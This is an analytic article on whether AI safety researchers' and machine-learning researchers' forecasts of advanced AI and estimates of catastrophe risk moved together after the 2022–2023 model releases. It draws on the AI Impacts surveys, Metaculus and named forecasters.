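# How AI safety researchers' risk estimates moved together after the AI releases of 2022 and 2023

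## The releases, the estimates and the question

AI safety is the field of research that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Its researchers often estimate how soon AI will reach a given level of ability and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Between March 2022 and March 2023, AI companies released several systems that surprised many specialists. Afterwards, many safety researchers predicted that advanced AI would arrive sooner than they had previously expected, and several famous ones expressed more alarm. But the surveys that measured estimates of catastrophe risk both before and after the releases found little or no rise.

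When many informed people revise their views in the same direction at about the same time, how much weight their number deserves as evidence depends on why they changed their minds.

### Six releases in twelve months

- 29 March 2022, Chinchilla. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that the large language models of the day had too little training text for their size. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) of an earlier model, Gopher, and four times the text. It took the same computation to train and scored better on a wide range of tests.
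- 4 April 2022, PaLM. Google trained a single language model with 540 billion parameters and reported gains in arithmetic, multi-step reasoning and code.
- 6 April 2022, DALL-E 2. This system from OpenAI, a San Francisco company, turned a typed description into a photorealistic image. Fortune (2022) illustrated the news with a corgi on a beach.
- May 2022, Gato. One network with one set of parameters played Atari games, captioned pictures, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm, as Reed, Żołna and colleagues reported in *A Generalist Agent* (2022).
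- 30 November 2022, ChatGPT. OpenAI (2022) put a language model behind a chat window and let the public use it free of charge. OpenAI's co-founder Sam Altman, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, called it an "early demo of what's possible".
- 14 March 2023, GPT-4. The model accepted images as well as text and passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, where GPT-3.5 had come in around the bottom 10%. The programmer Willison (2023) posted OpenAI's announcement the same day.

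These releases are very unequal as evidence. ChatGPT drew by far the largest audience, but OpenAI built it from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022, and used the same methods as it had for the older InstructGPT. A specialist who already knew those models learned rather little from ChatGPT about what AI could do, but a good deal about how quickly the public would start using it.

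Few people outside the field noticed Chinchilla, but it changed a number that forecasters use. Under earlier guidance, a laboratory with ten times the computing budget would make its model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. After training over 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion, or a little over three times each. The same computation could therefore produce a better model than people had assumed, provided the laboratory could find enough text.

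According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5. On a set of short Python programming tasks, the score rose from 48.1% to 67.0%. Progress was uneven, however, and both models ranked below the fifth percentile in competitive programming on the site Codeforces. The most interesting result for anyone who extrapolates trends was probably that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. Some specific abilities remained hard to predict.

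OpenAI also withheld the model's size, its training data and the amount of computing used to train it, so outsiders had to reason from the same short list of published scores. But more than 50 experts had already tested the model for OpenAI, including specialists in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), so some safety researchers may have revised their estimates before the release.

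### What people put numbers on

A catastrophe probability, or p(doom), is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss. People used the nickname on internet forums for years before newspapers took it up in 2023. There is no standard way to calculate it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes each figure as a subjective judgment about several things, including how soon advanced AI will arrive, how hard alignment is and how well governments will cope.

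Estimates use different definitions and time limits, which greatly affect the figures. In April 2023 the safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a probability close to 50% that humanity will have irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but about 20% that AI takes over. Either figure could appear in a list as his "p(doom)".

Surveys have the same problem. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) posed three versions of the extinction question, each to a different random group of researchers. The median estimate was 5% when the question was about "future AI advances" and 10% when it was about human inability to control AI, although the second event is narrower and so cannot be more probable. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of AI extinction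 risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the wording. AI researchers' estimates probably vary less, but a movement of a few percentage points between differently worded questions is very weak evidence that opinions changed.

A timeline is a person's probability distribution over when AI of a stated level will exist, usually summarised by its median year. The stated level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Grace and colleagues' surveys at the research group AI Impacts use a stricter standard, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

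Grace and colleagues collect three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent and fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to them. They then average everyone's curves and find the year at which the average reaches 50%. Half the respondents give years for fixed probabilities, and the other half give probabilities for fixed years. In 2023 the 50% point for HLMI was 17 years away among people who gave years and 34 years away among those who gave probabilities. The headline figure weights both formats equally, so a comparison between two surveys is fair only if both used the same mix.

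Surveys put the same question to many people at once. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus take probabilities from anyone who signs up and let them revise at any time, so they show much more precisely when people changed their minds. Much of the other evidence comes from interviews and from personal posts in which researchers explain their estimates. Some interviews are systematic, such as those Vael Gates held with around 100 AI experts about risk in 2022, which Field notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). But posts and press interviews favour people who enjoy giving numbers in public, and interviewers seldom ask the same person an identical question twice. The numbers can also look more exact than they are, since 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

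### Whose numbers they are

News reports tend to call everyone who gives such a number an AI expert, which runs together three populations.

AI safety researchers work on preventing the catastrophe in question. They are few, and surveys of them are small. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, ac and jonasschuett wrote to 135 safety and governance researchers in August 2020 and received 75 replies. Machine-learning researchers build and study AI systems, and most do not work on catastrophic risk. Grace and colleagues heard from 2,778 of them in 2023, about 15% of those they contacted, and warn that these respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. Forecasters make predictions on many subjects and track their accuracy. The best known are the "superforecasters", whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified by their results in forecasting tournaments. Most superforecasters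 have no background in AI.

The populations overlap slightly, since a safety researcher may publish at a machine-learning conference and also forecast on Metaculus, but their typical answers are far apart. Field asked 111 AI specialists how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. The safety group had at most about ten people, mostly from a single fellowship, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable.

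Another of Field's statements, that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, bears more directly on the releases. Safety researchers gave it an average rating of 3.57, academics 2.40 and industry staff 2.29. Someone who already believes that current methods lead to AGI will see GPT-4's scores as progress toward it, while someone who doubts this may see little more than an impressive product.

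### Odds and likelihood ratios

There is a standard way to say how far a piece of evidence ought to move a probability. It works with odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

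new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a researcher puts the probability of catastrophe at 10%, then sees a result she considers 60% likely if catastrophe lies ahead and 20% likely if it does not. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3, so her odds of catastrophe rise from 1:9 to 3:9 and her probability rises from 10% to 25%.

The same release can have very different likelihood ratios for different hypotheses. GPT-4's exam results might well be three times as probable if HLMI arrives before 2040 as if it arrives later. They could still be about equally probable whether or not AI ends in catastrophe, in which case the ratio for catastrophe is about 1 and p(doom) should stay about the same. Someone who sharply shortens her timeline but leaves p(doom) unchanged may therefore be consistent, depending on whether she thinks an earlier arrival leaves too little time to prepare.

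### Why a group's numbers move together

Shared evidence is the simplest explanation. Many people see the same public information, and each updates on it directly. After GPT-4's exam results were published on 14 March 2023, researchers who had never spoken to one another could have read the same table and shortened their timelines that evening.

Researchers also influence each other's estimates. A researcher may change an estimate because a respected colleague has done so, or because an outlying number is uncomfortable to defend. In some conditions, a series of such changes becomes an information cascade, in which later choices reveal nothing new. A person's all-things-considered estimate can therefore differ greatly from their independent impression, which is the estimate they would give before taking account of what others believe. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural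 networks, said in June 2024 that his own impression was more than 50%, but that his estimate was 10–20% after allowing for other people's views.

A shared method can make researchers' estimates move together even if the researchers never discuss them. Some forecasters derive timelines from models that project computing power, hardware spending and the computation that training requires. If two forecasters use the same model and its builder changes one input, both timelines shift at the same time, and any mistake in the model affects both.

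The estimates may also have risen because the surveys reached different people, without anyone changing their mind. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an audience at Harvard University who answered a question adapted from one to which machine-learning researchers had given a median answer of 5%. Before the event began, the audience's median answer fell in the 40–60% band. Some of that gap may come from small changes in the question and from more than two years of AI progress, but much of it surely reflects who chooses to attend such an event. If a survey series gradually replaced machine-learning researchers with people like these attendees, it would record a dramatic rise in concern even if no individual became more concerned. Grace and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem when they widened their survey from two publication venues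 in 2022 to six in 2023, but they found no notable effect on the answers.

In the real record, these causes are hard to separate. By the time Grace and colleagues ran their survey in the autumn of 2023, respondents had seen ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the publicity around two open letters about AI risk, so they had new evidence about both machines and other people's opinions in the same few months.

The difference is large for someone outside the field. Suppose an outsider starts at 10% and hears that two researchers have each gone from 10% to 25%. If each researcher saw a separate piece of evidence with a ratio of 3, the outsider should multiply by 3 twice, which brings the odds to 9 to 9 and the probability to 50%. If both read the same report, or one read it and the other copied the first, there is only one piece of evidence and the outsider should stop at 25%. Treating one report read by ten researchers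 as ten separate pieces of evidence would take the outsider past 99.9%, when the report still supports only 25%.

Ordinarily one could check the researchers' track records instead, but Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasting has no resolved forecasts to check against, so agreement tends to stand in for accuracy. Expert surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models have all moved toward earlier dates, and they themselves treat this as a stronger signal than a shift in any one of them, while granting that all these methods have serious limitations. This is reasonable, because agreement across methods makes it less likely that a fault in one method produced the shift. But it gives much less protection against the other causes, because the survey respondents, traders and model-builders were all watching the same releases and could read one another's forecasts.

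## How far forecasts of advanced AI moved, and when

The largest record of forecasts from before and after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 comes from two AI Impacts surveys. Grace and colleagues received responses from 738 machine-learning researchers between 12 June and 3 August 2022, and from 2,778 between 5 and 24 October 2023. The respondents had published at leading AI venues the year before each survey. Few were safety researchers, so the surveys are only indirect evidence about that group.

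In 2022 the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of being feasible by 2060. In 2023 it gave the same chance by 2047. The 2016 survey had put the year at 2061, so the forecast moved by one year in the first six years and by thirteen in the next fourteen months. (Some older accounts start from 2059, because Grace and colleagues later made small changes to their code and data cleaning.)

Grace and colleagues asked another group of respondents the same question in terms of jobs. They defined full automation of labour as the point at which, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than humans. The forecast year for a 50% chance of reaching this point moved from 2164 to 2116.

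| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation of labour, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 48-year fall in the forecast for full automation is larger than the 13-year fall for HLMI, but less reliable. The full automation forecast had moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, so about half of the fall only reversed that change. The earlier samples were also small, with 97 answers in 2016 and 202 in 2022, compared with 774 in 2023.

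Counted from 2023, the forecast times until HLMI and full automation both fell by about a third between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The combined forecast for HLMI went from 37 years away to 24, and the one for full automation went from 141 years to 93. The year by which respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance went from six years away to four.

Respondents to the 2022 survey gave almost the same year for HLMI as respondents had in 2016, although two surveys six years apart would miss a rise followed by a fall. Chinchilla, PaLM, DALL-E 2 and Gato had all come out before the 2022 survey opened. If the releases of spring 2022 changed these researchers' timelines, the change did not yet show in the combined forecast by August.

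AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as coming soon.

### Narrower tasks moved much less

Both surveys also covered 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, transcribing speech in a noisy room and writing a bestselling novel. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year of deciding to try. The forecast year by which a task had a 50% chance of being feasible moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. On average, it moved 1.0 year earlier.

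The task forecasts moved one year closer, while the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved thirteen. Comparing the shifts in years exaggerates the difference, because a task that people expect in eight years cannot move thirteen years closer. In 2023 respondents expected nearly all the tasks within ten years, so a one-year shift is perhaps a tenth of the time remaining. That is still much less than the HLMI forecast, which shrank by a third.

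This is hard to reconcile with the definition of HLMI, which requires machines to do *every* task, so HLMI can come no sooner than the slowest task on the list. One of the slowest was proving theorems publishable in a top mathematics journal. Among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, Grace and colleagues found practically no change in the forecast for that task (a shift of less than a tenth of a year, with an uncertainty of about seven years either way). Respondents seem to have revised a general impression of how close advanced AI is, without working through the individual tasks. Each respondent saw only four of the tasks, so none of them would necessarily have noticed the mismatch.

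The tasks that did move give some hint of what respondents were reacting to. In the same group, seven of the 32 shifts were large enough to pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance, when chance alone would produce one or two. All seven were toward earlier dates, and five of them involved language:

- writing a bestselling novel or story (6.1 years earlier)
- answering factual questions that have no settled answer (5.0 years)
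- transcribing speech (2.7 years)
- translating speech in a new language, learned from subtitled films (2.7 years)
- answering open-ended factual questions with web access (2.3 years)

The other two were reconstructing a scene on video from a new angle and running a five-kilometre street race in a robot body. Forecasts for laundry, LEGO and Atari games hardly moved. Among the occupations, the forecast for automating AI researchers moved about 22 years earlier, while the forecast for truck drivers did not move. We would expect roughly this pattern if people had spent the year watching language models improve, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because two language tasks that ChatGPT could already attempt, high-school history essays and simple Python programs, did not pass the test.

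Respondents' experience of their own fields changed less than their forecasts did. Grace and colleagues asked respondents whether progress in their area had been faster in the first or the second half of their time working in it. The share who said the second half was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. The HLMI forecast moved thirteen years closer, but probably not because most respondents had seen a sudden acceleration in their own line of work.

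### What the wording can and cannot explain

In 2023, survey respondents forecast HLMI in 17 years under one answer format and 34 years under the other. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift between surveys, so the shift might just be noise from the wording.

The two surveys' forecasts can be compared even if the question format affects the answers, because both surveys used the same wordings and split respondents evenly between the two formats. Suppose that asking for probabilities instead of years shifts the forecast by *d*. Each survey's combined result then shifts by roughly *d*/2. Subtracting one result from the other removes this shift, leaving the change in the forecasts between the surveys.

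This works only if *d* was about the same size in both years. If the format had mattered less in 2023 than in 2022, the combined year could have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Comparing people who answered in the same format rules that out. Grace and colleagues did this for those who gave years, using a test that sets aside the most extreme answers, and found that the average had fallen by 12.5 years (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4). For full automation of labour, the average fell by 37.5 years, with a much wider interval of 13 to 62. The format that produced the later forecast in 2023 gave 34 years, which was still below the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

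So the format only slightly weakens the claim that forecasts moved, but it greatly weakens the claim that researchers expect HLMI in 2047, because 2040 and 2057 are equally defensible answers.

The forecasts for tasks and jobs are even less consistent. Machines that can do every task, which the survey calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), can presumably do every job, yet respondents put full automation of jobs 69 years after HLMI. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The question about jobs also came after several about particular occupations, including one about which occupation would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may well have led respondents to give a later date.

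The forecasts also depend on how the answers are analysed. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reworked the 2023 answers by pooling the questions about tasks and jobs, taking the median of respondents' curves instead of the mean, and fitting the curves more flexibly. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski is not confident that the median is the better choice. The format effect appears in the raw answers, without any curve-fitting. The median respondent who gave a year put the 50% point for HLMI 20 years away, while the median respondent who gave probabilities reached 50% only at 40 years. For full automation, the answers barely overlap. Respondents who gave a year put the 50% point a median of 70 years away, while those who gave probabilities put the median chance within 50 years at only 10%.

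Adamczewski analysed only the 2023 survey, so there is no 2022 figure to compare with 2073. Comparing it with the published 2060 would make it look as though researchers had moved their forecasts thirteen years later.

The respondents also disagreed widely, and a group's average forecast can move a long way without its members agreeing any more than before. By Adamczewski's figures, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. The uncertainty band around the combined forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues attribute this to the larger sample and say it does not mean predictions had converged.

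### What a change of respondents can explain

The AI Impacts surveys are repeated cross-sections, meaning that they draw different respondents each time. A matched panel, which returns to the same people, would show how many individuals revised their forecasts and by how much. Two cross-sections give only the change in the average, and that has two parts:

change in the average ≈ change of mind within groups + (change in a group's share × difference between the groups)

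The second part can be large even when nobody has changed their mind. If half of a sample expects AGI in 2040 and half in 2080, the average is 2060. If the first group grows to three-quarters of the sample, the average becomes 2050.

The most obvious change to the sample was the move from two publication venues to six. About 42% of the people who opened the 2023 survey had published only at the added venues. The year by which they gave HLMI a 50% chance differed from that of the other respondents by only a quarter of a year. Multiplying that difference by 42% gives a tenth of a year, which is how much of the 13-year shift the new venues could account for. For full automation of labour, the groups differed by 6.3 years, so the new venues could account for nearly three years of the 48-year shift.

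Geography made a bigger difference. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and they made up about 39% of those who gave a region in 2023. Even if we unrealistically assume that there were none in 2022, their arrival would have made the combined forecast only about four years earlier. Grace and colleagues also found no significant relation between a respondent's time in the field and their HLMI forecast, which is some evidence against an influx of newcomers as the explanation. However, this check used only about 200 people, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

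The 2022 and 2023 respondents may still have differed in ways that nobody measured. Between 15% and 17% of those contacted took part, and after a year of headlines about AI, researchers excited by it might have been more willing to respond. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50 in 2023, both of which should limit this effect. Selection would also have to be very strong to produce a thirteen-year fall in the HLMI forecast on its own. Most of the fall therefore seems to come from researchers in 2023 thinking differently from similar researchers in 2022.

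### Metaculus users moved before ChatGPT

The two surveys don't show when in those fourteen months the change happened. Metaculus users update their forecasts continuously, and their record starts earlier. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, a forum post from spring 2023, plots the site's AGI forecasts over time. The expected year drifted later throughout 2021, then moved rapidly earlier during 2022 and 2023. The reversal began around the start of 2022, about eleven months before ChatGPT was released.

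Readers of the post disagreed about when the turn happened and what caused it. One placed it in December 2021 and was puzzled, because 2021 had already brought plenty of evidence that larger models work better, and nothing special seemed to have happened that December. This reader said Chinchilla, Gato, PaLM and DALL-E 2 would have been natural explanations if the turn had come in February 2022 or later. Another reader thought the data were too noisy to name a month, since some forecasts from early 2022 gave later years than some from late 2021. This reader suggested a possible cause was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning step by step before answering, because it was starting to attract attention at about that time. Another view was that users had revised their forecasts steeply once in early 2022 and had changed them little since.

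If the fall began in December 2021, none of the six releases in the usual story started it, although they may have kept it going. If it began in March or April 2022, Chinchilla and PaLM are good candidates for the cause. The plot doesn't show which date is right, but ChatGPT came too late to have started the fall in either case.

A few dated figures suggest a second fall. According to Grace and colleagues, the median for Metaculus's main AGI question was 2039 when the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed timeline forecasts in January 2023. By the time of the forum post a few months later, the median was about ten years away, or roughly 2033. Metaculus also has a question about "weak" AGI, which has less demanding criteria. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives its median on 31 October 2022 as 2028, and in spring 2023 it was a little over two years away. GPT-4 came out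 during both intervals and ChatGPT during the second. Given these falls, it seems doubtful that users' forecasts had stabilised after early 2022.

How fast the forecasts fell depends on the starting date. In a straight line fitted to the whole series, the forecast date for AGI moves 5.5 years earlier each calendar year, and extending the line puts AGI in October 2025. A line fitted to the forecasts from 2022 onward falls by 16 years per year and puts AGI on 31 October 2023. The Metaculus median in 2025 was 2031, so neither line was useful as a prediction. The first line also describes the series poorly, because it averages a rise and a fall.

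The Metaculus forecast may also have moved because different people were answering. Anyone can join, and interest in AI grew during these years. The plot does not separate users who changed their minds from users who arrived with shorter timelines, and no one has published a breakdown like the one Grace and colleagues made for their venues. The Metaculus record is therefore better evidence of when forecasts moved than of how many people changed theirs.

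Machine-learning authors revised their forecasts later than hobbyist forecasters did, even though they know the technology. One commenter on the forum post suggested that news about AGI sounded much like other technological hype until people could use the models themselves, and that only direct access let them tell GPT-4 from a product such as IBM's Watson. That could explain a late revision among the public. It works less well for researchers, who could read the papers, although a specialist in robotics or optimisation may have had little reason to try a language model before ChatGPT. Researchers may simply have moved later because most of them think about HLMI only when surveyed, while people who forecast AGI as a pastime follow the relevant papers and revise their numbers weekly.

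### Revisions with names, dates and reasons

On 3 August 2022, the day the 2022 AI Impacts survey closed, Stein-Perlman (2022), in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, drew attention to a revised forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Cotra forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is a different standard from HLMI, so her 2040 and the survey's 2060 are not directly comparable. But her forecast had moved by ten years while the survey average had moved by one.

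Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. Her odds rose from 0.18 to 0.54, a likelihood ratio of about 3. She described the change as gradual, the result of two years' thinking, and much of it had nothing to do with new AI systems. Her top-ranked reason was a lower bar for what counts as transformative. She had assumed that an AI would need to do nearly everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research, but now thought that automating most of machine-learning research would be enough, because this would speed up everything else. The continued success of larger models, and faster progress on some benchmarks than forecasters had predicted, were near the bottom of her list. The last item was a correction to her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, which had been too low by a factor of nearly ten.

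The forecasting group Samotsvety revised its estimate later and faster. In September 2022, it gave AGI a 32% chance within 20 years, or by late 2042 (Samotsvety, 2022). The group forecast again on 21 January 2023, after ChatGPT and before GPT-4, because Epoch AI wanted a current figure for its review (Samotsvety, 2023). To count as AGI, a machine had to avoid detection by judges trying hard to unmask it, while competing with a human who was in the top 5% for general knowledge and could consult experts. On average, eight forecasters gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, and their 50% year was 2041.

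Samotsvety says its previous figures were "a bit lower", which understates the change. The group now gave almost the same probability of advanced AI by 2030 as it had given four months earlier for late 2042. Its probability for late 2042 rose from 32% to about 50%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.

This revision is unusually informative because nearly the same people took part both times, so a change in who answered explains very little of it. The forecasters gave three reasons for the revision. First, they had spent more time on the question. Second, they relied less on general statistical rules, which estimate the chance of a breakthrough from how long people have tried without success, and more on imagining AI progress year by year, including the chance of a slowdown or a war over Taiwan. Third, they had spent a good deal of time using the latest systems, watched others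 build applications on them, and seen Microsoft negotiate a further investment of billions in OpenAI. Only the third reason is new evidence, and Samotsvety does not say how much of the shift it accounts for.

The group's good track record comes mostly from questions that resolve within a year. Its members also discussed the subject together, so their eight answers are not independent. The years by which they gave advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving still varied widely, from 2034 to 2060.

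Skill at forecasting did not by itself lead people to short timelines. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament on existential risks gave about a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030. That forecast dates from 31 October, less than three months before Samotsvety gave 31% for the same year. The two forecasts used different criteria for AGI, but the difference is hardly enough to explain a thirtyfold gap. Samotsvety warns that the members who chose to take part may have been those who find AI important.

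The same bias is stronger in public revisions by individuals. Matthew Barnett wrote *Updating my AI timelines*, in which he leaned weakly toward transformative AI before 2039 if nothing delayed it, because his forecast had changed. A safety researcher whose median stayed at 2050 through all six releases had little reason to write a post about it. Posts like Barnett's are useful for showing that particular people changed their forecasts and why, but counting them would overstate how many safety researchers did so.

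By January 2023, several well-known forecasts based on judgment had come close together, with Metaculus at 2039, Cotra at 2040 and Samotsvety at 2041. The formal models in Epoch AI's review differed far more, with medians that Grace and colleagues list as running from 2052 to beyond 3000. The judgment-based forecasts may have been closer because the forecasters all gave similar weight to recent progress, or because they knew one another's numbers.

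### Which population moved when

The forecast shifts below are listed in the order they began. The rows use different standards, so years can be compared only within a row.

| Who | Forecast | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra | Transformative AI, median | 2050 (2020) | 2040 (August 2022) | Stein-Perlman |
| Metaculus users | AGI | Drifting later through 2021 | Falling steeply from about the start of 2022 | *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* |
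| Machine-learning authors | HLMI, 50% year | 2060 (June to August 2022) | 2047 (October 2023) | Grace and colleagues |
| Machine-learning authors | Full automation of labour, 50% year | 2164 (June to August 2022) | 2116 (October 2023) | Grace and colleagues |
| Machine-learning authors | 32 narrower tasks, average 50% year | June to August 2022 | 1.0 year earlier (October 2023) | Grace and colleagues |
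| Samotsvety | Chance of AGI by late 2042 | 32% (September 2022) | About 50% (January 2023) | Samotsvety |
| Metaculus users | Weak AGI, median | 2028 (October 2022) | A little over two years away (spring 2023) | *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*; *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* |
| Metaculus users | AGI, median | 2039 (January 2023) | About ten years away (spring 2023) | Grace and colleagues; *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* |

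## Whether catastrophe probabilities rose

Estimates of extinction risk hardly changed between Grace and colleagues' 2022 and 2023 surveys, although the HLMI forecast moved thirteen years closer. In 2022, machine-learning researchers gave an average probability of 15.7% that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. In 2023 the average was 16.2%, and the median was 5% in both years. Other respondents estimated the chance that such a catastrophe will come from humans failing to control advanced AI. Their average fell from 20.5% to 19.4%, and their median stayed at 10%.

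Most respondents also answered a broader question, in which they assumed that HLMI will exist at some point and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The average probability for the worst outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

| Probability of | Survey | Answers | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
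| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 5% | 22.1% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 23% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 10% | 26.2% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from loss of control | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 26% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, given HLMI | 2022 | 559 | 14% | 5% | – |
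| "Extremely bad" outcome, given HLMI | 2023 | 2,704 | 9% | 5% | – |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. The spread, which matters for detecting herding, also stayed the same. In both years the middle half of answers covered 19 percentage points on the question about AI advances and 29 on the question about loss of control.

### How large a rise the surveys could have missed

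Few people answered the extinction questions in 2022, so those averages are imprecise. The average for AI advances rose by 0.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval, based on the standard deviations, of about −3 to +4. The average for loss of control fell by 1.1 points, with an interval of about −6 to +3. Different people answered the two questions, so the results can be pooled, which gives a change of roughly zero, plus or minus three points. That rules out a large rise among machine-learning researchers, but not a rise of one or two points. The medians would also miss a small change, because people tend to give round numbers, and someone whose estimate moved from 5% to 7% might well answer 5% again.

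On the broader question, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. That drop is too large to be chance, since a difference of more than about five points would be unusual with this many answers. But it's doubtful that researchers became less worried, because the average combined probability of extremely good and extremely bad outcomes also fell slightly. The 2023 answers were also inconsistent. Respondents put 9% on extremely bad outcomes, for which the question gave extinction as the example, but those whom Grace and colleagues asked directly about extinction or disempowerment gave averages of 14% to 19%, depending on the wording.

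*How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) compared the 2016 and 2022 answers to the broader question. The share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 50% chance had risen from 3% to 9% in this earlier period, although timelines did not change. When timelines later shortened, the average probability given to extremely bad outcomes fell.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspect the effective altruism movement influenced the framing of the extinction questions, since AI Impacts has taken money from funders in that movement who also backed campaigns about existential risk. If so, the answers may be too high, but the wording was the same in both years and would not easily hide a rise. AI Impacts also found the same 5% median among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social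 impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

The small number of safety researchers in the sample is a more serious limitation. Only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said they had taken a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and AI Impacts treats this as a rough upper limit on the share who belong to the AI safety community. Even if safety researchers made up a tenth of the sample and each raised their estimate by ten points, the overall average would rise by one point, which nobody could distinguish from noise.

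### No survey of safety researchers covers both dates

No survey of safety researchers appears to have used the same question both before ChatGPT and after GPT-4. Such a survey would help show whether their estimates rose.

The best candidate for an estimate from before the releases is in Bensinger's *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021). In May 2021 he wrote to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been because of too little technical safety research, and a 30% chance that this will happen because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended. When a reader asked whether he planned more surveys, Bensinger called it a one-off.

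Comparing this survey with a later one by someone else would be risky, as an earlier pair of surveys shows. Clarke and colleagues surveyed many of the same organisations in August 2020, nine months before Bensinger. Their respondents put the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI at a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. Their question also covered misuse of AI, so the answers should have been higher than those to Bensinger's question about unintended behaviour, but the median was only a third of Bensinger's. Taking both surveys at face value would mean that the field's median risk estimate tripled in nine months, long before ChatGPT.

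More probably, the surveys reached different people and asked them in different ways. Five of the 27 respondents who told Bensinger where they worked were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation known for its pessimism, and their median answer to the question about unintended behaviour was 70%. Only one of the 43 who told Clarke and colleagues where they worked was at MIRI. Bensinger also asked for a number, while Clarke and colleagues offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, which may have made low figures seem more normal.

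In February 2026, 59 people attending a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. This lies between Bensinger's two medians from 2021. Given the difference between the 2020 and 2021 estimates, however, a similar number from different people answering a different question is poor evidence that safety researchers' estimates stayed flat for five years.

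### A small group that gave estimates twice

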